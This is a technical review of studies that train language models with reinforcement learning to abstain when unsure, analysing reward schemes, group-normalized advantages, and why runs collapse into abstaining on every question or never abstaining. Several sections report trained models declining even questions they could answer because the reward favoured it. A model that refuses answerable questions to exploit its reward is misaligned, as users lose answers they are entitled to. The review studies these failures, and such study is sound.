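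On medical questions, penalizing wrong answers also reduced the number of right ones. Qwen3 1.7B, trained on MedMCQA without a penalty, got 50.1% right and 49.9% wrong. At λ = 1, it got 31.9% right and 21.9% wrong and abstained on 46.2%. At λ = 5, it got 6.3% right and 0.9% wrong and abstained on 92.8%, and at λ = 10 it abstained on 99.6%. Abstaining this often looks more reasonable here than on the puzzles. At λ = 10, answering raises the expected reward only if the chance of being right is above 91%, and none of the medical models reached that accuracy even on the questions they answered.

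Stating a penalty in the prompt had much less effect than training with it. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that an error carried a penalty of up to 100 points. None abstained on any of the 1,273 questions of MedQA, another medical test, but GPT-4o's abstentions rose from 4.9% to 20.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These models are now old, so current ones may behave differently. A single model trained on MATH with randomly varied penalties in its prompts shifted its abstention rate by only 8 percentage points between penalties of 0 and 10, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. The same difficulty arose with stated thresholds in the work of He and colleagues.

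### What the abstentions are good for

Mohamadi and colleagues combined separately trained models into a cascade. The λ = 10 model tries each problem first. If it abstains, the problem goes to the λ = 5 model, and so on down to the model trained without a penalty. The first answer given is final. On the puzzles, the cascade got 88.1% right and 11.5% wrong, abstained on under 1%, and used an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle.

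On MATH, the cascade got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong, almost never abstained, and used 1.58 queries per problem. A majority vote among four answers from the unpenalized model got 90.2% right and 9.7% wrong, so the cascade's advantage there is fewer queries, but it needs five trained models. Without the unpenalized model, the cascade got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, and abstained on 4.6%. The λ = 1 model alone does almost as well, with 87.6% right, 6.3% wrong and 6.1% abstentions, so the other three models seem hardly worth maintaining for this purpose.

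Asking one model again can work better. On the puzzles, the λ = 1 model got up to 64 tries, stopping once it gave an answer. Its share of correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and its errors rose to about 7%. It could therefore solve most of the puzzles it had declined, and "I don't know" often meant only that one attempt had failed.

Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 abstentions and found that 59% cited time or effort, in phrases such as "This is taking too long." The training prompt had told the model to abstain if it could not reach a clear answer within 4,000 tokens. A policy trained this way learns when to stop working as well as what it doesn't know, and the reported abstention rates do not separate the two.

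### Raising the credit for abstaining

Jha and colleagues trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on the same medical dataset:

| Model and training | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, untrained | – | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| Granite, *a* = −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| Granite, *a* = −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| Granite, *a* = 0 | 0.5 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
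| Granite, *a* = 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen, untrained | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen, *a* = −0.5 | 0.25 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| Qwen, *a* = −0.25 | 0.375 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen, *a* = 0 | 0.5 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen, *a* = 0.3 | 0.65 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Both models abstain more as the credit for abstaining rises, but Granite's abstention rate jumps from 7% to 78% between two adjacent settings. When it had to answer every question, Granite was right 46.8% of the time, which is between the thresholds for those two settings. A model that could not tell its good answers from its bad ones would answer everything when the threshold was below its accuracy and nothing when it was above. Granite could tell them apart somewhat, since 71% of the answers it still gave at *a* = 0 were correct, though that is only about 15 out of 21.

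Only the highest credit clearly reduced Qwen's errors. At *a* = 0, Qwen made as many errors as the untrained model and its share of correct answers was ten points lower, so training had no benefit. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Jha and colleagues recommend credits from about −0.25 to 0.3 for multiple-choice questions, but at the top of that range, Granite abstained on every question.

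Their open-ended experiment, on the MATH problems, gave a very different result. Untrained Granite, with permission to abstain, got 46.0% right and 54.0% wrong and abstained on 0.03%. Training with *a* = −0.25 raised accuracy to 66.0%, with 34.0% wrong and no abstentions. At the untrained model's abstention rate, only about one group of eight rollouts in 400 would contain an abstention, so the credit for abstaining was almost never applied.

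Before reinforcement learning, Jha and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, to get more abstentions into the rollouts. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the reference answers with "I don't know". In the other, based on a method called R-Tuning, they replaced the reference answers to questions that the model had got wrong before this training.

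On MATH with *a* = −0.5, the random version ended at 35.0% correct, 26.0% wrong and 39.0% abstaining. Jha and colleagues compare this with the untrained model and present it as halving the errors for a ten-point loss of accuracy. Compared with the run without supervised training, wrong answers were 8 points lower and correct answers 31 points lower. The R-Tuning version did even worse, with 21.3% correct, 33.7% wrong and 44.4% abstaining. Its correct answers never exceeded 32.4% at any credit they tried.

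The random labels may also have taught the model to choose poorly which questions to abstain on. On MedMCQA with *a* = 0, that version got 13% right and 14% wrong and abstained on 73%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 48%, about the same as Granite's when it answers every question. This is weak evidence at best, because the model answered only 27 questions.

Jha and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the R-Tuning version to too many abstentions, since about 60% of its answers after supervised training were "I don't know". That could explain the MATH results, but it doesn't fit MedMCQA, where the same version finished with abstention rates of only 4–8% at every credit from −0.5 to 0.1. At *a* = −0.25, it got 47% right and 45% wrong and abstained on 8%. The random version got 39% right and 40% wrong and abstained on 21%, which is better only if abstentions are valuable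 in themselves.

### Full credit for abstaining

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on real user requests that called for factual answers. A larger Qwen3 model compared each response with retrieved web documents. The reward was 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 if it found any, a method they call Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward. A response that makes no claims contradicts nothing, so "I don't know" earns 1. For short questions, the scheme is (1, 1, 0), with a threshold of 1.

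They tested the 8-billion-parameter model on PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works, and on GPQA. The prompt asked it to reply "I don't know" when uncertain:

| Test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA, after training | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA, before training | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA, after training | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

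The model still answered nearly half of PopQA, and 60% of those answers were wrong, so it was far from the point that the reward favours. But it chose well which questions to decline. When the prompt required an answer to every question, the trained model got 20.6% of PopQA and 48.8% of GPQA right. It would therefore have been right on only about 5% of the PopQA questions it declined and 17% of the GPQA questions it declined, compared with 25% for blind guessing on GPQA.

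Chen and colleagues argue that the model did not abstain on everything because a moderate KL anchor keeps its changes small. In their account, the easiest way to raise the reward with small changes is to keep the confident correct answers and replace the doubtful ones with abstentions.

This is doubtful as a full explanation because the anchor's coefficient for this model was only 0.001. Under the earlier formula for an anchor's effect, a model that starts out abstaining on a question 1% of the time, and is right 99% of the time when it answers, would score highest by abstaining more than 99% of the time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the anchor further. A coefficient this small may slow the drift towards abstention, but it can't determine where the drift ends.

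Chen and colleagues compared anchor strengths. With a coefficient of 0.001, a model learned to write very short, uninformative responses, but with 0.003 it did not. This shows that the anchor matters within the length of a normal run. However, they measured factual errors and the quality of chat responses, not how the anchor affects abstention on short questions.

The group comparison in GRPO offers another explanation. Under (1, 1, 0), an abstention and a correct answer to the same question get the same advantage, so the update favours neither and only makes errors less likely. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are correct and one is wrong. The update reinforces the seven correct answers, and once all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the reward no longer changes the model. If one rollout abstains and the rest are wrong, the update reinforces only the abstention. A model that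 is often right and seldom abstains at the start can therefore become selective during training, although abstaining on every question would earn at least as much. The graph agent of Godin and colleagues didn't start out this way, which may be why it ended up declining everything.

The training data probably helped too, because user requests usually call for a paragraph or more and a bare "I don't know" is an unlikely response. The model thus had little direct practice in earning full reward by declining short questions, and its abstentions on PopQA largely carried over from longer writing. Chen and colleagues also planned to stop any run that lost more than 10% on a general benchmark, but they mention using this rule only for a run with a different reward. Training on short questions at several anchor strengths and tracking abstentions over time would separate these explanations.

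### Comparing the four studies

All four studies found settings that turned many errors into abstentions without a comparable loss of correct answers. In the studies that varied the scores, models generally abstained more as errors became more costly relative to abstaining, but how much a model abstains is much harder to predict from the scores. Jha and colleagues and Mohamadi and colleagues both trained on MedMCQA with (1, 0, −1). Granite 2B abstained on 78% of the questions, answered 15% correctly and got 6% wrong. The corresponding shares were 46%, 32% and 22% for Qwen3 1.7B, and 16%, 56% and 27% for Qwen3 4B. Models that knew more to begin with abstained less, as expected with a fixed threshold, but the training set-ups also differed.

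The effect of raising λ can differ greatly between tasks, even for the same model. For Qwen3 1.7B, raising λ from 0 to 1 lowered the share of correct answers by about 6 points on logic puzzles and 18 on medical questions. This may be because long reasoning produces more signs of a failed attempt than recalling a fact does. The medical questions were also harder for this model, which may explain some of the gap.

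The prompts also differ. Jha and colleagues told the model to answer only if certain, even in runs where answering with a 25% chance of being right would have scored better on average than abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues stated the point values in their maths and medical prompts, while Wei and colleagues asked the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The models learned to respond partly to these prompts, so the measured abstention rates may not hold when users don't mention abstaining.

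The studies prefer metrics that score abstention differently. A model that declines every question gets a perfect 0% on Chen and colleagues' hallucination rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly. It also gets 100% on Jha and colleagues' "abstention recall", which divides abstentions by abstentions plus errors, but 0 on Wei and colleagues' truthfulness score. Mohamadi and colleagues emphasize accuracy on answered questions, which is undefined for such a model and can be very high for one that answers only a few easy questions.

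## How group-relative training alters the abstention credit

The models in these studies followed their thresholds only loosely, partly because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In many groups, this division removes all information about the size of the abstention credit. The effect is easiest to see under (1, *a*, 0), where the threshold is *a*.

### When the size of the credit counts

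Suppose two of eight rollouts abstain, earning a credit of *a* each, and the other six are wrong and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25*a* and the standard deviation is about 0.43*a*. Each abstention is 0.75*a* above the mean, so its advantage is 0.75*a* ÷ 0.43*a* = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Because *a* cancels, a credit of 0.01 gives the policy the same push towards abstaining as a credit of 0.9. Li and colleagues' formula for groups of right and wrong answers applies to any group with only two different rewards, and depends only on the share of rollouts that got the higher one.

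The credit also cancels when a group contains only correct answers and abstentions. Its size matters only if all three outcomes occur:

| Eight rollouts | Credit *a* | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Abstained, without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 abstained, 6 wrong | 0.9 | – | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.68 |
| 2 abstained, 6 wrong | 0.01 | – | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.0075 |
| 6 correct, 2 abstained | 0.9 | +0.58 | −1.73 | – | −0.08 |
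| 6 correct, 2 abstained | 0.01 | +0.58 | −1.73 | – | −0.74 |
| 1 correct, 3 abstained, 4 wrong | 0.5 | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 | +0.19 |
| 1 correct, 3 abstained, 4 wrong | 0.1 | +2.62 | −0.20 | −0.51 | −0.06 |

In the last two rows, one of the five answers is correct, a success rate of 0.2. An abstention's advantage is positive when *a* is above this rate and negative when *a* is below it. Group-relative training therefore applies the threshold rule separately to each group's small sample of answers. The advantage has the right sign for that sample, but the division distorts its size.

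That distortion can make training favor abstaining even when answering earns more on average. Suppose the policy is right on 20% of its answers to some question and the credit is 0.1, so answering earns twice as much as abstaining. In a group with two abstentions and six answers, all six answers are wrong about 26% of the time, and each abstention then gets an advantage of +1.73. If any answer is correct, the abstentions get a negative advantage, but usually a small one, such as −0.15 when one answer is correct and −0.42 when two are. Their average advantage is +0.22, so training makes abstaining more likely. In groups of this make-up, the policy would have to be right about 25% of the time for that average to fall to zero. Cutting the credit to 0.01 lowers this threshold only to about 22%.

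Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the average push on an abstention is proportional to *a* − *p*, so the break-even point stays at *a*. A small credit then produces a small update. Leaving out the division has a drawback when error penalties are large, as He and colleagues found with stated thresholds near 1.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, provide direct evidence of how little the size of the credit can matter. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns, with the reply "not enough information" counting as an abstention. They also scored the agent's citations, but normalized those scores separately, so the arithmetic above applies to the part of the advantage that comes from the answer. When training started from the standard model, the results were:

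| Credit *a* | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 92.1% |

A threshold of 0.05 should make an agent abstain only on questions it has almost no chance of answering correctly. But training used groups of 16 rollouts, and if four of these abstain, the average update favours abstaining until the agent gets about 15% of its answers right. An agent that has not yet learned to search may well be below that on many questions.

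The size of the credit did matter when Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. Raising the credit from 0.2 to 0.4 and then 0.6 increased abstentions from 23.9% to 33.8% and then 42.1%. This is probably because an agent that can already search gets more questions right, so more of its groups should contain all three outcomes, but they do not report how many groups of each kind they had. Raising the credit to 0.8 increased abstentions by only another two percentage points, and accuracy on the answered questions stayed at about 75%, below the higher threshold of 80%.

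### The abstention trap

Early in training, hard questions produce many groups without a single correct answer. If a few rollouts in such a group abstain, the update favours abstaining, whatever the size of the credit. To find out how common these groups are, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, sampled eight responses per question from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B before any reinforcement learning, using two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA. They excluded groups with only one kind of outcome and groups with only right and wrong answers, since neither directly affects abstention. Groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominated the rest.

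Gao and colleagues call the result an "abstention trap". In their runs with the fixed scheme (1, 0, −1), abstentions rose quickly while correct answers fell. With batches of 64 questions, the policy soon abstained on everything, so every advantage became zero and learning stopped. The drift reinforces itself because a group with more abstentions contains fewer answers and is less likely to include a correct one. If the policy's answers are right 20% of the time, all of them are wrong in 26% of groups with six answers and in 64% of groups with two.

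Under (1, 0, −1), where the threshold is 0.5, abstaining is the right choice on a question with a 20% chance of success. But training can raise that chance, and a policy that abstains early makes fewer of the attempts it would have learned from. On NQ, training with the binary reward raised Llama's accuracy from 38.7% to 56.3%.

### KARL's reward and its two stages

KARL estimates what the policy knows from its eight rollouts per question. If at least one is correct, KARL treats the question as within the model's current "knowledge boundary" and scores a correct answer 1 and both an abstention and a wrong answer −1. If none is correct, an abstention scores 1 and a wrong answer −1. The estimate uses the same rollouts as the update, so it changes as the policy improves, unlike the 256-sample labels that Wei and colleagues prepared before training.

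This reward changes the advantages only in groups that contain correct answers, abstentions and errors, so it does not affect the groups that cause the trap. When all three outcomes are present, KARL gives abstentions the same negative advantage as errors. In the group with one correct answer, three abstentions and four errors, the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. In groups with only errors and abstentions, an abstention still scores higher than an error, and because there are only two reward values, the advantages are identical to those under (1, 0, −1). The same is true of groups with only correct answers and abstentions.

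Training therefore has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the binary reward, under which a group with no correct answer has no effect on the policy. The other half use KARL's reward, which keeps some abstentions alive. In the second stage, which takes up the last half of training, every question uses KARL's reward, so the policy learns to abstain where it still fails. Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 NQ questions, with short answers and no written reasoning. These are their results for Llama on NQ:

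| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Fixed (1, 0, −1) | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL's reward, no first stage | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| First stage throughout | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Full KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL's reward without the first stage did about as well as the fixed scheme, as expected from the arithmetic. Most of the gain came from delaying the pressure to abstain. Compared with the untrained model, full KARL cut errors by 38.6 percentage points and raised correct answers by 4 points. The binary reward is a harder comparison because it shows what the model could have learned. Compared with that baseline, KARL had 27 points fewer errors and 13.6 points fewer correct answers, so it lost about one correct answer for every two errors it avoided.

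On NQ, KARL gave 7.8 percentage points more correct answers than the fixed scheme and 5.2 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the credit for a correct one. It did clearly better than the fixed scheme on questions unlike those in training. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, KARL got 57.7% right and 9.5% wrong, while the fixed scheme got 39.0% right and 4.0% wrong. That is more than three extra correct answers for each extra error.

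For Qwen on NQ, the comparison favors the fixed scheme instead. KARL answered 26.3% of questions correctly and 24.2% incorrectly, compared with 11.9% and 5.1% for the fixed scheme, so most of KARL's additional answers were wrong. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gives 2.1 for KARL and 6.8 for the fixed scheme. Gao and colleagues still rate KARL far higher, 51.3 to 26.0, because they use a reliability score on which declining every question earns 0, the same as getting every question wrong.

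The rule that one correct rollout makes a question answerable also sets a threshold for abstaining. An abstention scores 1 only if none of the other rollouts is correct, so abstaining earns more on average than answering when the probability of this is greater than *p*, the probability that an answer is correct. If the other seven rollouts all answer, the break-even point is where (1 − *p*)⁷ = *p*, at about 0.20. If only three of them answer, it is about 0.32. The threshold therefore rises as the policy abstains more, which strengthens the drift.

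Smaller groups have the same effect. With four rollouts per question, KARL abstained on about 57% of NQ questions and answered 32.2% correctly. Results barely changed between eight and sixteen rollouts, although the larger group should have lowered the threshold further, to about 0.13. The share of binary-reward questions in the first stage also had an uneven effect. Raising it from 50% to 75% increased final abstentions from 40.6% to 47.0% and lowered correct answers from 42.7% to 39.3%, which the account of the trap does not predict.

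### TIAR and the doubled gap

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses the group to judge difficulty, but changes the credit gradually. It starts from rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and computes *p̂*, the share of correct answers among the rollouts that answered. Abstaining avoids an expected loss of 1 − *p̂* and forgoes an expected gain of *p̂*, so the credit for abstaining is the difference, 1 − 2*p̂*. This credit is 1 if every answer in the group was wrong, 0 if half were right, and −1 if all were right.

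Pan and colleagues criticize the fixed scheme for using a threshold of 0.5 on every question, but their credit of 1 − 2*p̂* keeps the same threshold. Answering is worth 2*p̂* − 1 on average, so abstaining is better when 1 − 2*p̂* is greater than 2*p̂* − 1, which again means *p̂* below 0.5. With a credit of 0, abstaining already earns 1 − 2*p̂* more than answering. The derivation in effect counts this difference twice by using it as the credit, which strengthens the incentive to abstain below the threshold and to answer above it.

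Putting this credit into the reward has a side effect, which the paper calls coupling. All rollouts in a group share one mean and one standard deviation, so a higher reward for abstentions also changes the advantages of the answers. TIAR avoids this by computing the advantages with a credit of 0 and then adding 1 − 2*p̂* to the abstentions only. In the group with one correct answer, three abstentions and four errors, *p̂* is 0.2 and the credit is 0.6:

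| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit of 0 | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |
| Credit of 0.6 in the reward | +1.34 | +0.87 | −0.99 |
| 0.6 added after normalization | +1.98 | +1.14 | −0.90 |

On a hard question, where correct answers are rare and most worth reinforcing, adding the abstention credit to the reward reduces the advantage of the one correct answer by about a third.

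Pan and colleagues tested the coupled version on AbstentionBench, 20 datasets that include questions a model should decline to answer, such as those with a false premise. Average accuracy was 66.31%, 0.76 percentage points lower than with the fixed scheme. Abstention F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of warranted abstentions the model made, was 72.60, 0.15 points higher. Both differences are small and come from single runs with one random seed, but accuracy fell on 16 datasets and rose on only six, which makes a real loss in accuracy more plausible.

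The evidence that TIAR improves on the fixed scheme is weak. With Llama 3.1 8B, it had the higher abstention F1 on 17 of 31 subsets of the benchmark, and average accuracy was almost the same, 72.6% compared with 72.7%. Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that TIAR had the best F1 in five of six categories, but this is true only if a category counts when TIAR came first or tied with either of two models. They also varied the strength of the adjustment. On FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, accuracy was 54% with no adjustment, 37% at a strength of 0.3, 56% at 0.5 and 55% at 1. They conclude that a weak adjustment destabilizes training. Chance variation between runs seems at least as likely an explanation, and if it is that large, it is much larger than the differences between the methods.

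Adding the credit after normalization also removes the cap on the push towards abstaining. In a group with two abstentions and six wrong answers, each abstention now gets +2.73 instead of +1.73, so TIAR's push is strongest in the groups that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap. The run did not collapse, but it lasted only 20 steps, about two passes through 656 questions.

### A credit that adapts during training

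Zhang and colleagues designed abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL) to prevent the collapse they had seen with fixed credits. It sets a separate credit for each question, then corrects all the credits during training.

The credit for abstaining depends on the agent's success rate *p* on the question, measured beforehand with a version of the agent that always answers. The credit is 1 − *p*^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. For a question with a 20% success rate, γ = 1 gives a credit of 0.8, and γ = 0.2 gives about 0.28. A lower γ makes abstaining less attractive, especially on hard questions.

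The agent is right with probability *p*, however the credit is computed, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when *p* is above 1 − *p*^γ. For γ = 0.2, the break-even success rate is about 25%. The paper instead describes *p*^γ as the expected reward for answering, which would put the break-even rate at about 3%. As the agent improves beyond its measured rate, answering becomes worthwhile on more questions.

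The second part compares the share of abstentions in each batch with the share that the credits imply. If the agent abstains too often, the credit falls, reaching −1 if it abstains on everything. For example, with a credit of 0.3 and an expected abstention rate of 30%, the credit reaches zero once the agent abstains about 46% of the time. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, lowering the credit from 0.3 to 0.05 doesn't change the training signal, but lowering it below 0 makes abstaining score worse than a wrong answer, so training then discourages abstaining. A moving average and fixed steps keep the credit from changing sharply with every batch.

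AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 prevented the collapse. Starting from the standard model, the agent answered 45.9% of questions correctly and abstained on 24.6%. With the initial fine-tuning, the comparison with fixed credits was:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit of 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed credit of 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
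| Fixed credit of 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

Compared with a credit of 0, AWA-RL at γ = 0.2 avoided nearly seven errors for each correct answer it lost. The fixed credit of 0.2 avoided about as many errors but lost almost three times as many correct answers. AWA-RL's advantage mostly disappeared at higher abstention rates. At γ = 1, it got two points more right and almost two points more wrong than the fixed credit of 0.6.

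Zhang and colleagues do not report a run that used only the individual credits or only the batch correction. The correction more likely explains why training from the standard model succeeded, because a positive credit of any size gives the same advantages in groups without a correct answer. All the results come from one 7-billion-parameter model.

### No abstentions, nothing to reinforce

The opposite failure occurs when no rollout abstains, because the update then has no abstention to reinforce. Gao and colleagues tried a version of KARL that used the binary reward for every question in the first stage, and the model stopped abstaining. KARL's reward would have favoured abstentions in the second stage, but the model produced none. It finished with 55.5% right, 44.5% wrong and no abstentions.

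The closest evidence on how many abstentions would be enough comes from a study of a different rare action. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a text game in which a key usually opens a chest. Occasionally the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. After the key fails twice, switching tools is the better choice. By changing the example games the models first learned from, they controlled how often a model would switch tools before reinforcement learning began.

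The model learned the switch in 21 of 30 training runs when the examples included it in one of 23 such decisions. It learned the switch in none of the 90 runs where the frequency was at most one in 232, and training in those runs cut the switch's small initial probability by a quarter to a half. In nearly every run, the model learned to switch either for all nine kinds of obstacle tested or for none of them.

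The best predictor of whether a run learned the switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. The chance of learning it was about one in ten with 10 such groups, even with 35, and nine in ten with 80. Dividing by the standard deviation raised the number of groups needed by about half. The number of groups mattered more than the number of attempts. With the same 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten with groups of 256. More training could also make a rare switch learnable, as 15 of 20 runs learned the one-in-232 switch when trained four or eight times as long.

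Unlike the switch, an abstention doesn't need luck to count as a success, because in a group with no correct answers, any credit above the score for an error is enough. But the model still has to produce one. In the MATH experiment of Jha and colleagues, about one group in 400 contained an abstention, so reaching 35 such groups would take about 14,000 groups. This is only a rough estimate, because the figure of 35 comes from a synthetic game and models of at most 85 million parameters.

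The model must also abstain on questions where abstaining is rewarded. When Gao and colleagues trained only on questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time, nearly every group contained a correct answer, so KARL almost never rewarded an abstention. The trained model abstained on 0.5% of NQ questions and got 51.0% wrong.

Training therefore has to keep abstentions from disappearing without letting them become too common. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) encountered both problems with search agents in *BAPO*. A credit of 0.5 for abstaining, given only in groups with no correct answer, led a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain instead of working on difficult questions. This rule is nearly the same as KARL's, and it failed in much the same way when used from the start of training.

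Liu and colleagues' solution is to switch the credit off early in training, but turn it back on whenever abstentions fall below 5% of responses. Once accuracy on a validation set has stopped improving for five steps, the credit applies to all questions except those where at least half of the rollouts give different answers, because the policy still seems to be exploring there. From then on, if a group contains no correct answer, the method resamples it up to twice, until a correct answer or an abstention appears. They report that the full method improved a combined measure of overall accuracy and accuracy on answered questions for all four of their test sets.

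## Why some runs end with one response to everything

Some of the runs described so far ended with the model abstaining on every question, including ones it could answer. In others, the model stopped abstaining entirely. Three papers from 2026 try to predict which outcome will occur and explain why a model that has settled on one response rarely leaves it. All three rely on comparing a guaranteed reward with an uncertain one.

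### A certain reward against an uncertain one

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, compare a sure response, which always earns *b* points, with an attempt that earns *r* points if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* earns *pr* on average. Suppose *k* of the *n* rollouts in a group give the sure response and the others make the attempt. After training subtracts the group's mean reward, the expected advantages are:

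- sure response: (*n* − *k*)/*n* × (*b* − *pr*)
- attempt: *k*/*n* × (*pr* − *b*)

The value of *k* affects the size of these advantages but not their sign. In any group that contains both responses, the average update favours the attempt if *pr*/*b* is above 1 and the sure response if it is below 1. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore predict that the model will keep making attempts if *pr*/*b* is above 1 when *p* is measured before reinforcement learning starts.

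To apply this to abstention, add λ to each score in (1, 0, −λ). A correct answer then earns 1 + λ, an abstention λ and a wrong answer 0, so *b* = λ and *r* = 1 + λ. Setting *p*(1 + λ) equal to λ gives the largest penalty at which answering still pays:

λ* = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

This is the threshold formula again, since *pr*/*b* is the success rate divided by the answering threshold *t*. In Chow's rule, *p* is the chance of being right on one question, whereas here it is the model's average success rate over the training questions, and the prediction is about the whole run.

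Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 1.5B, which was right in 70.1% of its answers before training. That gives λ* = 2.34. They trained for 100 steps with four penalties, subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation:

| Penalty λ | Threshold *t* | Runs | Abstentions on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (λ*/4) | 0.37 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 (0.8λ*) | 0.65 | 1 | 3% |
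| 2.93 (1.25λ*) | 0.75 | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 (4λ*) | 0.90 | 2 | at least 99% |

The run at 1.25λ* was expected to collapse, but its accuracy when answering passed 75% within 40 steps, and from then on answering earned more than abstaining. Most of that rise was probably real improvement, because accuracy also rose from about 72% to 79% in the runs at λ*/4, where the model almost never abstained. Some of it could have come from declining hard problems. At 4λ*, accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, well short of the 90% that this penalty requires, and the model stopped answering between steps 40 and 80.

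The collapsed models abstained even on problems that the original model had solved in all eight samples, although answering these would have earned close to a full point each. At penalties below λ*, the models still answered most problems on which their own chance of success was below the threshold. The average success rate thus determined whether the models answered or abstained on nearly every problem, easy or hard. Only the model trained at 1.25λ* was somewhat selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems that the original model had solved in at most five of eight samples and on 1% of the others.

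### How the gate closes

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can stop answering easy questions along with hard ones. They model abstention as a gate that the policy passes through before it produces any answer. Let *x* be the probability of answering and *v* the gate's score, which is the log-odds of answering, so *x* = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)). The policy answers half the time at a score of 0 and about once in 10,000 attempts at a score of −9.2.

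Training adjusts *v*. Under (1, 0, −λ), answering earns *m* = (1 + λ)*p* − λ points on average and abstaining earns 0, so the expected reward is *xm*. A small change in *v* changes *x* by *x*(1 − *x*) times as much, so the gradient of the expected reward with respect to *v* is *x*(1 − *x*)*m*.

The KL anchor is meant to pull the gate back towards its starting score, *v*₀. For a choice between two options, the divergence from the starting model changes with *x* at a rate of *v* − *v*₀. Converting from *x* to *v* multiplies this rate by the same factor, *x*(1 − *x*), so the anchor's force towards *v*₀ has size β*x*(1 − *x*)|*v* − *v*₀|. Both forces disappear as *x* approaches 0, because *x*(1 − *x*) also approaches 0.

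As an example, take a penalty of 4, which gives a threshold of 0.8, and a starting model that answers 88% of the time. It is right 95% of the time on easy questions, where answering earns 0.75 points on average, and 30% of the time on hard ones, where answering loses 2.5. With β = 0.01, the forces on the gate are:

| Answer rate *x* | Easy question | Hard question | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | +0.079 | −0.26 | 0 |
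| 0.5 | +0.19 | −0.63 | +0.005 |
| 0.01 | +0.0074 | −0.025 | +0.0007 |
| 0.0001 | +0.00008 | −0.00025 | +0.00001 |

The common factor shrinks all the forces together, so it explains why the gate moves slowly once it is nearly closed, but not why it closes on easy questions. If each question had its own gate, each gate would settle at *v*₀ + *m*/β, which is +77 for the easy questions here and −248 for the hard ones. Both values give the right decision. Che and colleagues prove that such a policy follows the threshold rule, except on questions very close to the threshold.

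The trouble comes from an offset that all questions share. In their model, the gate score is an internal signal between 0 and 1, multiplied by a learned weight, plus this offset. If half the questions in the example are hard, answering everything loses 0.875 points per question, and the offset falls for easy and hard questions alike. The model could still separate easy questions from hard ones by making the weight large, but the weight's gradient contains the same shrinking factor, so the weight grows only with the logarithm of training time. Because the signal is bounded, the weight must outgrow the fallen offset before any question gets through the gate again. The model can recover, but the time needed rises exponentially with the weight it has to reach.

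Collapse in this model requires three conditions to hold together:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The questions share a readout with a limited range.
- Abstaining is an action that the policy samples during training.

They propose removing the last condition, so that the model would answer every question and state a confidence, and the threshold would apply only after training.

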